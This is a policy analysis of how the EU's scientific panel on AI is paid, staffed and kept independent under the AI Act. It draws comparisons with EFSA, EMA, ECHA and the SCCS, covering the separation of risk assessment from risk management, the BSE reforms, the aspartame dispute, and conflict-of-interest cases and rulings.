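Under Article 9 of its implementing regulation, the Commission pays a member of the AI panel only if it has appointed that member as rapporteur or contributor for a task the AI Office requested. Each task has one rapporteur and two contributors, so at most three of the 60 members are paid for it.

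Members without one of the three paid roles on a requested task can claim travel expenses, and subsistence if the secretariat agrees, within the limits of the European Commission's budget for this. In its call for applicants, the Commission asked members to attend meetings systematically, take part in preparatory work and comment on documents. At EFSA, a member doing the same work would receive €450 for each day of meetings and another €450 for preparation. The experts who supplied questions for the AI Office's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic would have been paid for it only if they held one of the three roles.

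A qualified alert that members prepare on their own initiative seems to fail the second condition, because the AI Office hasn't requested it. In the preamble, the European Commission likewise promises "adequate remuneration" for tasks carried out at the AI Office's request.

The AI Office could get round this by asking the panel to examine a particular model, because the Commission could then pay three members to do it. That would work well when the Office already shares the panel's concern. It wouldn't help if the Office had missed the danger or preferred not to pursue it, which is when an independent warning is most useful.

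The regulation doesn't state a daily rate but refers to the Commission's existing rules on paying outside experts. The European Commission's *Contracts*, part of an online manual for experts who evaluate and monitor EU-funded projects, gives a rate of €450 a day, calculated to the nearest half-day. Experts who travel can also receive €168 a night for accommodation and €113 a day for meals, local transport and insurance. The manual doesn't mention the AI panel, so the panel's rate could differ. If the same rate applies, an expert would earn €9,000 before tax for 20 days' work.

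| Type of work | Daily rate | Pay for 20 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EFSA panel member, at the 2020 rates | €450, for meetings and preparation alike | €9,000 |
| EFSA individual scientific adviser | €360 | €7,200 |
| AI panel rapporteur or contributor, on a task the AI Office requested | €450, if the general rate applies | €9,000 |
| AI panel member preparing an alert on the panel's own initiative | None | €0 |

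The figure for EFSA assumes ten days of meetings and ten of preparation. On that basis, EFSA's panel members and the AI panel's rapporteurs would earn about the same per day. EFSA and the AI panel differ in how many people they pay and for what work.

A university professor with a secure salary may be able to do 20 unpaid days a year, if the university agrees. This is harder for someone who runs a small testing organisation or depends on short research contracts, but the panel needs such people because they have recent experience of testing models. The complaints from EFSA's institutes suggest that even salaried experts can't always rely on their employers to give them the time.

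Paying all 60 members for 20 days a year at €450 a day would cost the Commission €540,000, less than 0.1% of EMA's revenue. Alternatively, the Commission could keep the present system and pay for own-initiative work once, say, a third of the panel agreed that a suspicion deserved investigation. Members could not then bill the Commission for pursuing every concern of their own, and the AI Office would no longer control which investigations get paid.

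The Commission pays the AI panel's members, so the panel does not depend on fees from the companies it examines. Article 69 of the AI Act allows for fees when the panel helps national authorities, but member states would pay them. The panel depends financially on the AI Office, which decides what work to request.

### The AI Office's own staff

Unpaid experts can achieve more if someone else does the routine work. EFSA has 183 panel members and the equivalent of 268 full-time employees working on scientific assessment and advice, or about three employees for every two experts. At that ratio, the AI panel would need almost 90 employees. The AI Office's safety unit had fewer than half that many staff in June 2026, and supporting the panel was only part of their job.

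The comparison is rough, because EFSA's staff handle hundreds of questions a year, including some that never reach a panel, while the AI Office oversees a much smaller number of companies. The Joint Research Centre also shares the work of the panel's secretariat. But AI companies release new models every few months, and the safety unit has to read their risk assessments, follow up incidents and prepare possible legal cases at the same time. The groups behind November's open letter want the Commission to evaluate models as well, which would add a good deal of work for a unit of about 40 people.

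Using panel members for these evaluations would give the AI Office skills it may lack, but Article 9 doesn't clearly cover paying them for this, so the Commission would probably need separate contracts. The Commission must also check whether an evaluation would compromise a member's current work for the panel and, if so, give that panel work to someone else. Each member who works on an evaluation may therefore leave the panel with one fewer person to advise on the same company.

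## Should those who assess a risk be kept apart from those who decide about it?

A panel member who evaluates a model for the AI Office both advises on the law and helps enforce it. In food safety, the EU keeps such jobs apart. Scientists do the risk assessment, estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. Officials and politicians then do the risk management, deciding what to do about it. The EU assigned these two jobs to separate institutions after the BSE crisis. The idea of dividing them came from the United States, although the committee that made it famous had advised against separate institutions.

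### The Red Book

Around 1980, American regulators were in disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and critics of their decisions often blamed the underlying risk assessments. Congress wanted to know whether a separate body should do the assessments instead. A committee of 14 experts from universities, companies, a trade union and elsewhere answered in the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), commonly called the Red Book.

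The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. For a solvent in drinking water, scientists would ask whether it causes a particular illness, how the probability of illness rises with the dose, and how much of it people drink. Finally, they would combine the answers into a description of the risk and its uncertainty. Risk management starts when someone weighs the possible responses, considering cost, engineering and politics.

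The committee thought the four steps required judgement as well as science. If rats develop tumours at very high doses, for example, assessors have to choose a mathematical model to estimate the risk at the much lower doses people encounter, and the data often can't show which model is right. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". It wanted federal agencies to agree on common written guidelines for them in advance, with exceptions allowed when the evidence justified them.

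The National Research Council rejected a separate organisation for risk assessment. It thought the main problem was a shortage of data, which moving the scientists would not fix. It also expected separation to make assessors slower to respond to regulators' needs and to disrupt useful communication between them. It recommended that agencies keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it, explain their assumptions in writing and submit major assessments to independent scientific review.

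### BSE and the move to a separate agency

In 1996 the British government announced a probable link between BSE in cattle and a fatal human brain disease, variant CJD. At the time, the Commission's main scientific committees on food sat inside the departments for industry and agriculture. According to *A European Food and Public Health Authority* (James, Kemper and Pascal, 1999), a review the Commission had requested, companies often asked to meet the officials who served the committees, and gave them position papers before and after meetings. The officials passed on only some of the papers, presumably to shield the scientists from pressure. Even if that was their reason, staff in a department responsible for an industry were choosing what its scientific advisers read.

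The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry. In a leaked draft of its report, the Spanish member Manuel Medina Ortega criticised the Commission for apparently putting the beef market ahead of public safety (European Voice, 1997). In its final report, the committee blamed both the Commission and the British government for serious failures but did not accuse either of a deliberate cover-up. It also told the Commission to overhaul its expert committees (The Independent, *EU to seek pounds 1bn refund from Britain over BSE crisis*). In February 1997 Parliament gave the Commission until the end of the year to reform or face censure (The Irish Times, *Procedures are reformed after BSE criticism*).

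The Commission moved the committees to its consumer-policy department, under Commissioner Emma Bonino, and separated responsibility for scientific advice from responsibility for legislation (CORDIS, *Consumer health and food safety*). Horst Reichenbach, who ran the department, said his job was to show everyone that the experts were "as independent as possible" (Mann 1997, *New boss takes on challenge of EU food safety*).

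More than 1,500 scientists applied to join the eight new specialist committees and a Scientific Steering Committee. The steering committee produced 279 opinions and reports in six years and spent almost three-quarters of its time on BSE, according to the European Commission's short history, *The Scientific Steering Committee (SSC)*. The Commission published the committee's opinions almost immediately, and the scientists amended several after outside criticism. Members received no salary and often did the work in their spare time.

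So a committee inside the Commission could be productive and open, but James and colleagues still concluded that scientific advice should be moved out of the department. The committees couldn't demand data from other departments, had too little support and had no real connection to Parliament. They also had too few people for an emergency. When dioxin contaminated food in 1999, they had to delay other work to deal with it.

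The European Commission's *White Paper on Food Safety* (2000) proposed an independent authority to assess risks and explain them to the public. It left the decisions to the Commission for three reasons. Handing regulation to an independent body could weaken democratic accountability, the Commission needed to control both the rules and their enforcement, and the EU treaties did not allow such a transfer.

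James and colleagues wanted the assessors to stay closer to the decision-makers. They proposed an authority in Brussels whose staff would also analyse policy options and help to manage crises. They thought the existing committees heard too little about how safety rules worked in practice to estimate people's actual risks well. They also warned that the public might see separating the two groups as a way for each to blame the other. EFSA was instead based in Parma and had no policy role.

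The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), known as the General Food Law, created EFSA and wrote the division between assessing and managing risk into law. It defines risk management as a process "distinct from risk assessment", though it also describes the two as interconnected. Decision-makers must take EFSA's opinions into account, together with "other legitimate factors". If scientists have identified a possible harm but are still uncertain about it, decision-makers may take provisional precautions. EFSA can describe the uncertainty, but decision-makers determine whether it justifies a ban.

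### How the three agencies divide the work

EFSA comes closest to assessing risk alone. When its scientists assess a sweetener, they estimate how much a person can safely consume every day, without considering its value to diabetics or whether a ban would close factories.

At EMA, the CHMP must also judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. A drug might give patients with advanced cancer three more months of life on average but leave one in ten with permanent nerve damage. No trial can show whether the extra time is worth that risk, so the CHMP has to make a value judgement. People tolerate this partly because the same patient receives the benefit and bears the risk, and can still refuse the drug after talking to a doctor. The CHMP also does not consider price, which national governments negotiate later.

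Restricting a chemical may protect workers in one industry while raising costs for customers of another. Because ECHA splits the work between two committees, anyone who disagrees with the Commission's choice can see whether RAC found a small risk or SEAC found a large cost. SEAC still makes value judgements, for example when it compares avoided illness with a company's expenses, but critics can find them in a separate document.

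### For and against the division

Supporters of separating risk assessment from decision-making think it protects scientists from political pressure. A scientist whose boss has to keep beef farmers happy may find it hard to report that beef could kill people. Reporting this is easier when the scientist's committee belongs to another body and its opinion will be published regardless.

Supporters of separation also value the record it leaves. If EFSA calls a substance safe and the Commission bans it, or the reverse, voters can see that the Commission made a political choice and ask for its reasons. Ministers can't easily claim that the science left them no choice. Separation appealed to consumer groups early on. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, thought the post-BSE committees were a great improvement, but its spokeswoman warned the experts against making "political judgements", as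 *Expert committees play key role in bid to restore public confidence* reported.

Critics reply that experts can't avoid such judgements. Before scientists can assess a risk, someone must decide which harms to look at, what counts as evidence, how much is enough and how to handle uncertainty. Making Science Public's *Risk assessment policy as regulatory science* (2014) lists these questions and describes an argument by Erik Millstone and colleagues that different answers to them can explain the trade disputes over beef hormones, genetically modified maize and a hormone that makes cows produce more milk. On this view, two countries can competently read the same studies and still disagree about whether a product is safe.

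This is the same "risk assessment policy" that the American committee named in 1983. In *In regulatory policy-making, how do, and should, science and politics interact*, Millstone (2026), who works on science policy at the University of Sussex, argued that scientists should not make this policy because they have neither the competence nor the democratic mandate to choose how cautious society should be. In 2007 the members of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international body for food standards, including the EU, unanimously agreed that decision-makers should set these policies before an assessment begins, after consulting the assessors and other interested parties. Millstone says that the European Commission and national governments have failed to do so, and that scientists therefore make the choices and present them as science.

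*Risk-assessment policies*, a study of Codex and five countries, reached a similar view. It found that every authority had such policies and that the choice was whether to state them openly. Patrick van Zwanenberg, another critic, thinks many regulators and companies have reasons not to. Van Zwanenberg argues that when outsiders question the assumptions behind a technology's regulation, these bodies often insist that regulation is a technical matter, which leaves less room for trying other approaches.

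The critics' remedy could let politicians get the result they want by telling scientists how to treat evidence, which the reforms after BSE were meant to stop. The Codex rule reduces this danger by requiring politicians to give their instructions in advance. A minister who wants to save one product will find that harder through a public rule that applies to hundreds of products than by privately influencing one assessment. Legislators have already set some rules of this kind. EU pesticide law, for instance, generally bars active substances in the two highest categories for causing cancer, with narrow exceptions.

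### A test case: aspartame

Aspartame is an artificial sweetener found in many diet drinks. In December 2013 EFSA's panel on food additives completed a full reassessment and kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Scientists had originally derived this limit by taking a dose that seemed not to harm rats, 4,000 milligrams per kilogram, and dividing it by 100 to allow for differences between rats and people and among people. There are biological reasons for a large safety factor, but they don't require exactly 100, so the limit also reflects a decision about how cautious to be.

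Millstone and Dawson (2019), in *EFSA’s toxicological assessment of aspartame*, asked whether the panel had been equally alert to false alarms and false reassurance. They sorted 154 studies by whether each appeared to indicate possible harm, then compared this with how reliable the panel had judged each study to be.

| What the study appeared to show | Studies | Panel treated as reliable | Panel treated as unreliable |
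| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sign of possible harm | 81 | 62 | 19 |
| Possible harm | 73 | 0 | 73 |

The panel accepted 77% of the reassuring studies and none of those that indicated harm. This difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove bias. Small or badly run experiments can produce false alarms, so a panel that applied one standard fairly might still reject many more of the studies that indicated harm. Millstone and Dawson also classified the studies themselves, and another reader might classify some of them differently.

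Kass and Lodi replied in a *Letter to the editor regarding the article ‘EFSA’s toxicological assessment of aspartame’* (2020) that EFSA had set its method beforehand and had gathered evidence through public calls for data and extensive literature searches. They pointed out that most of the studies predated the international guidelines for toxicity tests and good laboratory practice. That is a good reason to treat many of them with suspicion, but it explains the gap in the table only if the studies that found no harm were generally newer or better run than those that found harm.

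The dispute supports part of each side's case. EFSA published its method and its judgements on individual studies, so two outsiders could count those judgements and challenge the result. This would have been much harder in 1995, when Commission officials ran secretive committees. But openness made the challenge possible, and the Commission's committees became fairly open after 1997 while still part of the Commission.

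EFSA's reply addresses the suspicion that the panel made up its rules as it went along, but not the critics' main point. Millstone's complaint is that EFSA's scientists, rather than anyone with a political mandate, chose how good a study must be before it counts against a sweetener already on sale. When the studies on both sides are weak, a strict standard keeps the product on the market. A more cautious government might prefer to restrict it until someone runs a better experiment. Toxicologists can say how likely each approach is to be wrong, but they have no special authority on which mistake is worse.

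The critics also have trouble respecting the division. Millstone and Dawson (2020) continued the argument in *Why did EFSA not reduce its ADI for aspartame*, and in the rest of the title they ask why EFSA did not recommend ending the sweetener's use. But under the General Food Law, the Commission and the member states decide whether to permit aspartame.

### The committees that stayed in the Commission

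EFSA took over only the committees that dealt with food, feed, animals and plants. The European Commission replaced the others with three new committees of its own, according to its *Commission reorganises its non-food scientific advisory committees* (2004). Later reorganisations left two. The Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety (SCCS), which ECHA is due to take over, assesses cosmetic ingredients such as hair dyes, preservatives and sunscreen filters. The Scientific Committee on Health, Environmental and Emerging Risks (SCHEER) covers subjects as varied as sunbeds, electronic cigarettes and electromagnetic fields.

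These two committees are structured most like the AI panel. The Commission chooses their members, who are outside scientists, through an open call. No agency supports them, and Commission staff run their secretariat. The Commission also writes most of the questions they answer. It typically asks the SCCS whether an ingredient is safe at a certain concentration and, if not, what concentration would be. The committee answers, and the Commission proposes a rule.

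For cosmetics, though, the Commission has kept some of the separation between assessing risks and writing rules that it created in 1997. The department responsible for industry and the single market drafts the rules, while the health department provides the secretariat for the Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety (SCCS). Officials who draft the rules, and who may want to please cosmetics companies, therefore don't manage the scientists who assess those companies' products. The AI panel has less protection because the AI Office both uses the panel's advice and helps to run the panel.

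Moving the SCCS to ECHA would take one of the EU's last in-house committees out of the Commission shortly after the EU set up a new one there for AI.

### Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable?

The table shows how the AI panel's position compares with the others.

| Body | Who estimates the harm | Who weighs it against benefits or costs | Who runs the secretariat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
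| EFSA | EFSA's panels | The Commission and member states | EFSA |
| EMA | The CHMP, with the PRAC | The CHMP | EMA |
| ECHA, for restrictions | RAC | SEAC, then the Commission and member states | ECHA |
| SCCS | The SCCS | The Commission and member states | The Commission's health department |
| AI panel | The company, then the AI Office with the panel's advice | The company, then the Commission | The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre |

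The AI Act does not specify how much systemic risk may remain after a company has tried to reduce it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, asks signatories to define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can then object. It is as if a manufacturer proposed and justified the acceptable daily intake for its own sweetener.

If the Commission doesn't set a level itself, the panel may end up doing so without meaning to. Suppose 20 people with no laboratory training try to complete one step in growing a dangerous virus with a new model's help, and 20 others try without it. Five succeed with the model and two without. The panel's scientists can say that a difference this small could easily be due to chance, and they can estimate how many more participants a better trial would need. But whether the AI Office should wait for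 that trial or immediately make the company restrict the model depends on how bad a missed danger would be compared with a false alarm.

Article 90 leaves much of this choice to the panel, because its members may send an alert when they have "reason to suspect" a concrete risk. One member might take that to require a statistically clear result, while another might act on three extra successes because the possible harm is a pandemic. If the alert fell short of 31 votes, an outsider couldn't tell whether the members disagreed about the biology or about how cautious to be.

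The Codex approach would help here. After consulting the panel and others, the Commission could publish instructions on how to treat inconclusive results, whether a company's own tests count before anyone has repeated them, and what comparison to use when similar help is already available online. The instructions would have to be fairly general, because a rule about a particular test could be out of date within months, while a rule about who bears the burden of proof would last longer. Choosing that rule would be a political decision, and the Commission would have to defend it to Parliament and the member states.

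### Does it matter who runs the secretariat?

The experience before 1997 gives some reason to worry. Officials at the agriculture department could affect scientists' conclusions without dictating them if they could influence what the scientists read. The AI Office can influence the panel in other quiet ways, through the requests it makes and its say over the panel's procedures. The European Commission's regulation on the panel is inconsistent about who appoints a rapporteur for a task. Under the preamble, the chair and the secretariat appoint one together, but under the binding article, the Commission makes the appointment and only has to consult the chair.

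The AI Office also encourages European companies to develop and use AI. Its position is therefore uncomfortably similar to that of the old agriculture department, which looked after both the beef market and the scientists who advised on beef. But the Office could also put pressure on experts to find against a company, because once it has opened a case it will want advice that supports it. A company facing a large fine could then complain that the same office investigated it and managed the supposedly independent experts.

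But the American committee was right that separation causes delay. The panel's questions about the summer's incidents reached OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks, and an agency in another country might have been slower. A new agency would also take years to build. The Commission proposed a food authority in January 2000, but the Commission's old steering committee was still meeting in April 2003. AI companies would release many new models before a similar body could take over from the panel.

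Dividing the work better within the present secretariat would cost much less. The Joint Research Centre, which doesn't enforce the AI Act, could handle conflicts of interest, choose documents for members and lead negotiations over the panel's procedures. The AI Office would still explain what it needed and answer technical questions. The panel must review its procedures with the secretariat at least every two years, and could ask for these changes then.

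The Commission could also publish the questions the AI Office asks the panel. The General Food Law, as amended in 2019, calls for openness about each stage of a food decision, starting with how officials frame their requests for scientific advice. The list of documents that the AI panel's secretariat must publish doesn't include such requests. If the Office asked only whether a model was more dangerous than its predecessor, for example, the panel could truthfully answer no even if both were too dangerous to sell.

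## How independent have the experts been?

Companies can also influence scientific committees by employing the experts, funding their research or giving them seats on advisory boards. Between 2010 and 2012, such ties embarrassed EFSA and EMA. EU auditors then examined EFSA, EMA, ECHA and the EU's aviation safety agency, and concluded that none managed conflicts of interest adequately. Critics have found many ties but have rarely been able to prove that one changed a scientific opinion. EU courts no longer require that proof and can annul a decision if the procedure left legitimate doubt about an expert's impartiality.

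### EFSA's chair and the food industry's institute

Diána Bánáti, who ran a food research institute in Budapest, became chair of EFSA's management board in October 2008. Two years later it emerged that Bánáti was also a director of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), which food, chemical and drug companies finance. Bánáti had not declared the position, according to a European Voice report reproduced in GMWatch's *EFSA chair moves to food industry lobby group*, and the French Green politician José Bové demanded Bánáti's resignation from EFSA.

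Bánáti resigned from ILSI instead, and EFSA's board re-elected her as chair on 21 October 2010 (GMWatch, *EFSA chief resigns industry position*). When she accepted a job as ILSI Europe's executive and scientific director in May 2012, EFSA asked her to leave. It said the new job was incompatible with her role and cited a code of conduct that obliges board members to consider how the public might see their activities (New Food, *EFSA Management Board Chair resigns*, 2012).

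EFSA argued that the board cannot review or influence scientific opinions, which are the panels' responsibility. That is a good answer to any suggestion that Bánáti altered a particular opinion, and nobody produced evidence that she had. But the board appoints the panels' members, so its chair has some say over who assesses the industry's products.

In 2008 Suzy Renckens, who had run EFSA's unit for genetically modified organisms, joined the biotechnology company Syngenta less than two months after leaving the agency. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, concluded that EFSA had not thoroughly assessed the potential conflict of interest. The Ombudsman also thought that negotiating such a job while still at the agency could itself be a conflict. EFSA pointed out that only two of the 160 staff who had left since 2004 had gone to companies in its field. But the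 head of a unit has more influence, and more inside knowledge that a company could use, than most of the others who left.

### EMA's director becomes a consultant

Thomas Lönngren stepped down as EMA's executive director on 31 December 2010. A few days earlier he had told the agency that he planned to start a consultancy and join company boards. In a letter of 11 January, the European Medicines Agency (2011) replied that it had no objections, given his assurances that the work would cause no conflict of interest. Six days later he signed a contract with NDA, a consultancy that helps drug companies get their products approved.

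The consumers' organisation BEUC and other campaign groups wrote to the Commission to complain that there seemed to have been no cooling-off period and no restriction on what Lönngren could do for NDA's clients (BEUC, 2011). EMA's board then asked for details and looked at the case again. In a formal decision of 17 March, the European Medicines Agency (2011) listed the activities he had reported, including strategic advice to NDA's management.

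The board approved those activities and said he had not misused confidential information, but it set limits for the next two years. He could not take an executive job in the pharmaceutical industry, and the board restricted his advice on products EMA regulates and his professional contact with the agency's staff and committees (RAPS, *EMA moves to restrict ex-chief's consulting activities*, 2011). His lawyers said he would advise NDA on health technology assessment, which helps health systems decide whether a treatment is worth paying for, and would stay out of regulatory matters (*Lobby groups call for closure of “revolving door”*).

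In December 2011 campaigners sent the Commission further evidence. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, the evidence showed that Lönngren had set up his consultancy in November 2010, while he still ran EMA. The agency had relied on his assurances in its first reply, and imposed conditions only after outsiders objected.

### Parliament delays its approval

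Each year the European Parliament decides whether to grant EU bodies "discharge", its final approval of how they spent their money. On 10 May 2012, two days after Bánáti resigned, it postponed discharge for EFSA and EMA because of how they handled conflicts of interest. It also postponed discharge for the European Environment Agency, according to Agence Europe's *No 2010 spending discharge for three agencies* (2012).

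The vote on EFSA was close, at 321 to 306. The accompanying resolution, which explained Parliament's reasons, passed by 481 votes to 128. Parliament wanted EFSA to treat current or recent participation in ILSI's activities as a conflict of interest, according to the European Parliament's *2010 discharge* summary for the agency. Parliament was also concerned about the cost of meetings of EFSA's 15-member board, which averaged €92,630 each, nearly three times as much as those of the next most expensive agency board.

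The European Parliament's *2010 discharge* summary for the European Medicines Agency criticises the agency for relying mainly on trust when it looked at experts' declarations of interests, and for letting Thomas Lönngren, its former executive director, move into consultancy almost immediately after he left. Parliament voted 340 to 268 to postpone the discharge, its formal approval of how the agency had managed its budget, because it wanted to read the auditors' report first.

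EFSA had already spent the money, just under €73 million of EU funding for 2010 (FoodNavigator's *MEPs delay EFSA budget approval over conflict of interest and spending concerns* (2012)). But when Parliament delayed approval, it told both agencies to report on their reforms by the end of June. It later granted the discharge, with recommendations on conflicts of interest, as Parltrack records.

### What the auditors found

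The European Court of Auditors' *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012) covered practice at four agencies up to October 2011. The Court rated EMA's and EFSA's rules as the most advanced of the four, but several of its worst examples came from these two agencies, because they had not always applied their rules or had left gaps in them.

At EMA, the auditors found a committee member with private interests that the agency itself considered incompatible with membership. The member kept attending meetings, and the Commission reappointed them for another three years. The member's new declaration left out the organisation that had caused the problem, which was inconsistent with their published CV. EMA had no power to dismiss a member whom the Commission had appointed.

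EMA's rules had gaps as well. An expert with a current grant from a drug company could be the rapporteur for that company's medicine. EMA did not consider a spouse's large shareholding in a drug company when deciding what an expert could work on. It also did not check how the national authorities handled their own assessors' conflicts of interest.

ECHA kept its employees' declarations in sealed envelopes and had neither reviewed nor acted on them. When the auditors opened some, they found that one senior employee had declared renting an apartment to a company with many applications at the agency. Another, who ran a unit that dealt with many applications from a large company, had declared previously working for that company.

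One of the auditors' examples from EFSA concerned scientific opinions as well as money. Most members of one scientific body had advocated a concept in publications, workshops and other expert groups before EFSA asked them to review it. Two of its experts were advising a private organisation while they reviewed a concept. EFSA had concluded that neither case was a conflict of interest. It told the auditors that the concepts came from international standards and that scientists can't become experts on a subject without getting involved in it. It also argued that having 21 members from different disciplines on each panel would prevent any one person from having too much influence.

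A panel can restrain one enthusiast that way, but not a majority who already agree. But EFSA was right that prior involvement is hard to avoid, because a rule excluding everyone who had published a view would exclude most of the experts worth consulting.

The European Food Safety Authority also defended its record, reporting that in 2011 it had screened more than 8,000 declarations of interest against almost 40,000 agenda items and excluded experts from all or part of its work 356 times. The European Medicines Agency replied to the audit that it had to balance impartiality against expertise, because excluding too many specialists could produce worse assessments and harm patients. By then it had closed some of the gaps. It said it now restricted experts whose household members had direct interests or whose institutions received money from a company, and a procedure for dealing with experts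 who broke its trust had taken effect in April 2012.

### Counting ties at EFSA

Corporate Europe Observatory used the declarations of interest on EFSA's website to estimate how many of the experts on the agency's panels had ties to industry. *Unhappy Meal* (2013) put the share at almost 60% of 209 experts. *Recruitment Errors* (2017), which repeated the exercise after EFSA had renewed the panels, put it at 46%.

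Corporate Europe Observatory counted direct financial links, such as consultancy for a company, and indirect ones, such as work for an industry-funded body like ILSI. It judged these links against EFSA's whole remit. EFSA objected that it judges an expert's interests against the work of that expert's panel. For example, if an animal disease specialist on the animal health panel advised a chocolate manufacturer, Corporate Europe Observatory would count this as a tie, but EFSA would see no conflict because the panel never assesses chocolate.

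EFSA's method is better for deciding whether someone can fairly assess a particular product. But the campaigners had a reasonable argument for theirs: many food companies make products that several panels assess, and an expert who hopes for more consultancy work may not want a reputation for being hard on industry. The two percentages are best read as a measure of how closely food science and the food industry work together, and they can't show how many opinions were biased.

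### The agencies' rules

In June 2017 EFSA adopted a stricter policy. Experts must wait two years after working for or advising a company before they can join a panel that deals with its field. They may not own shares in companies that EFSA's work affects, and private money may make up no more than a quarter of the research budget they control. Corporate Europe Observatory welcomed the waiting period but wanted it to cover EFSA's whole field, not only the panel's.

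EMA distinguishes more finely between ties. A current job at a drug company, or shares in one, rules an expert out. Most past ties lead to three years of restrictions, which vary by task. For example, an expert may be allowed to answer a committee's questions but not to lead an assessment. Even after the three years, a former executive of a company can't work on its products, and someone who led the development of a medicine can't work on that medicine.

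ECHA's founding law is less detailed and leaves much to the agency's judgement. It requires committee members to declare their interests every year. They must also announce any interest that affects an item on a meeting's agenda, and they can't vote on that item. ECHA has added its own policy to these rules.

| | EFSA | EMA | ECHA | AI panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When experts declare interests | Every year, and at meetings | Every year, and at meetings | Every year, and at meetings | On applying, before appointment and when something changes |
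| What rules them out | Jobs in the industry, shares in affected companies, too much private research money | A job at a drug company or shares in one | An interest in an agenda item bars them from voting on it | A job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence |
| Cooling-off period | Two years, in the panel's field | Three years for most ties, longer for former executives and lead developers | None in the founding law | None |
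| Who checks | EFSA | EMA | ECHA | The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre |
| Sanction for breaking the rules | Dismissal, after a breach-of-trust procedure | Dismissal, after a breach-of-trust procedure | Measures under ECHA's breach-of-trust rules | Dismissal or other "appropriate measures" |

EFSA has used its sanctions. By the time of the 2012 audit, it had opened breach-of-trust procedures against two experts, both of whom resigned. It then checked for bias in the opinions they had contributed to.

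### How independence became a matter for the courts

EU institutions have to treat people and companies impartially, a duty that the Court of Justice divides into two parts. Subjective impartiality means that nobody involved in the decision shows bias or personal prejudice. Objective impartiality means that the procedure offers enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about possible bias. A company that relies on objective impartiality doesn't have to show what an expert thought or did.

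The Court applied this test to the CHMP in 2019, in a case brought by the German company Dr. August Wolff about a hormone cream. The committee's rapporteur worked for the German medicines authority, which had started the EU procedure and was in a legal dispute with the company over the same product. The Court annulled the Commission's decision against the cream as far as it concerned the company. The conflict came from the rapporteur's job at a national medicines authority, not from industry money, and such authorities supply most of the CHMP's experts.

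The Spanish company Pharma Mar went to court over the refusal of its drug Aplidin, arguing that experts whom EMA had consulted were not impartial because they had ties to its competitors. Aplidin was a treatment for multiple myeloma, a cancer that starts in the bone marrow. The CHMP had twice advised against it, and the Commission had refused authorisation in July 2018. In October 2020 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, agreed with Pharma Mar and annulled the refusal, partly because the court treated a university hospital that employed experts as if it were a drug company.

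Germany and Estonia appealed, although neither had any stake in the drug. They could see that this reasoning might disqualify large numbers of hospital doctors, who do much of Europe's clinical research. In June 2023 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment and sent the case back. The Court was worried that EMA might run short of people with detailed medical knowledge if it couldn't use experts from university hospitals.

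The Court was stricter nine months later, in *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA*. A small French company, D&A Pharma, wanted to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. The CHMP advised against it and, when the company asked for a re-examination, consulted an ad hoc group of experts. One of them had ties to a rival product. The Commission refused authorisation in July 2020, and the General Court upheld the refusal.

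On 14 March 2024 the Court of Justice set aside that judgment and annulled the refusal, nearly four years after the Commission had issued it. The court held that EMA's policy did not do enough to keep people with interests in rival products out of such groups, so the procedure failed the test of objective impartiality. It also objected that the CHMP had not consulted its standing advisory group on psychiatry. The ruling did not put Hopveus on the market, because the judges had not decided whether the drug worked. In mid-2024 the Commission also withdrew its refusal of Aplidin and sent that application back to EMA.

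Companies that lose cases can therefore use the same rules as campaigners against industry influence. Wolff, Pharma Mar and D&A Pharma all wanted to overturn decisions against them. If the Commission fines OpenAI, for instance, OpenAI's lawyers will look for panel members who have worked for Anthropic or Google, or who have campaigned against OpenAI.

They would have a harder task than D&A Pharma in one respect. The law requires a CHMP opinion before the Commission can decide on a medicine, so a flaw in the opinion can easily lead a court to annul the decision. The AI Office, however, can investigate a company without the panel. If it gathers its own evidence and panel members only suggest questions, a court might well find that one member's ties made no difference. A case that began with a qualified alert, or relied on an evaluation by panel members, would be more vulnerable to such a challenge.

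### What the AI panel's rules allow

Article 68 of the AI Act requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and the AI Office must "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts of interest (ai-act-law.eu).

The European Commission's implementing regulation turns this into a fairly narrow ban. During their two-year term, members may not be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". That qualification is open to interpretation, but presumably it covers a paid advisory role at Google and not an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. The Commission's call for applicants left out the qualification and barred anyone with a contract with a provider, which, taken literally, would have excluded most people who use AI at work.

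Applicants had to declare much more than the regulation prohibits. The form covers jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, seats on advisory boards, research support and expert testimony over the past five years. It also covers current investments that are worth more than €10,000 in one organisation or carry at least 5% of its votes, as well as patents and the interests of spouses, parents and children. Members must also report upcoming activities, so the Commission could learn of a planned move to an AI company before the member signs a contract, which is the stage that worried the Ombudsman in the Renckens case.

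A declared tie doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Commission officials decide whether it amounts to a conflict of interest, and if it does, they can refuse the appointment or exclude the member from particular meetings, drafts or votes. Officials therefore use their own judgement about shares in a company and research money from one, whereas EFSA restricts both by rule.

The rules differ most clearly on past jobs. Miles Brundage, one of the panel's two American members, worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024. The Commission appointed him to the panel in June 2026, about 20 months later. EFSA's two-year rule would have kept him off until October 2026. But someone who has worked at OpenAI knows how such a company makes decisions about safety, and the AI Office has few other ways to learn this. Brundage's past job is public knowledge, and the Commission can keep him out of work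 on OpenAI if it sees a conflict.

The ban also applies only to the expert, not to the expert's employer. An organisation that tests models for AI companies may have contracts with several of them, while its employee on the panel has none. The declaration form covers part of this gap because it includes a question about support for the applicant's research organisation, but under the regulation officials still have to decide whether such support is a problem.

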